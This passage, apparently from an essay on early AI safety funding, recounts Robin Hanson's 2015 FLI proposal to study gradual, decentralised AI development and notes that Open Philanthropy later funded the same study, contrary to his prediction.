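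Hanson, one of the rejected applicants, asked FLI in May 2015 to support a three-year study of what would happen if AI came from a gradual accumulation of software, with no single project in control. In his proposal, which is included in George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he argued that people could target their solutions better if they first learned how AI was likely to develop, so he did not think all early work was premature. He wrote that without FLI's money, "most likely" no one would fund or pursue the study for a while. The university's budget for the same study requests $264,525 over three years, starting in May 2016, and names Open Philanthropy as the sponsor. Hanson knew his own plans and prospects better than any evaluator could, yet his prediction seems to have proved wrong within a year.
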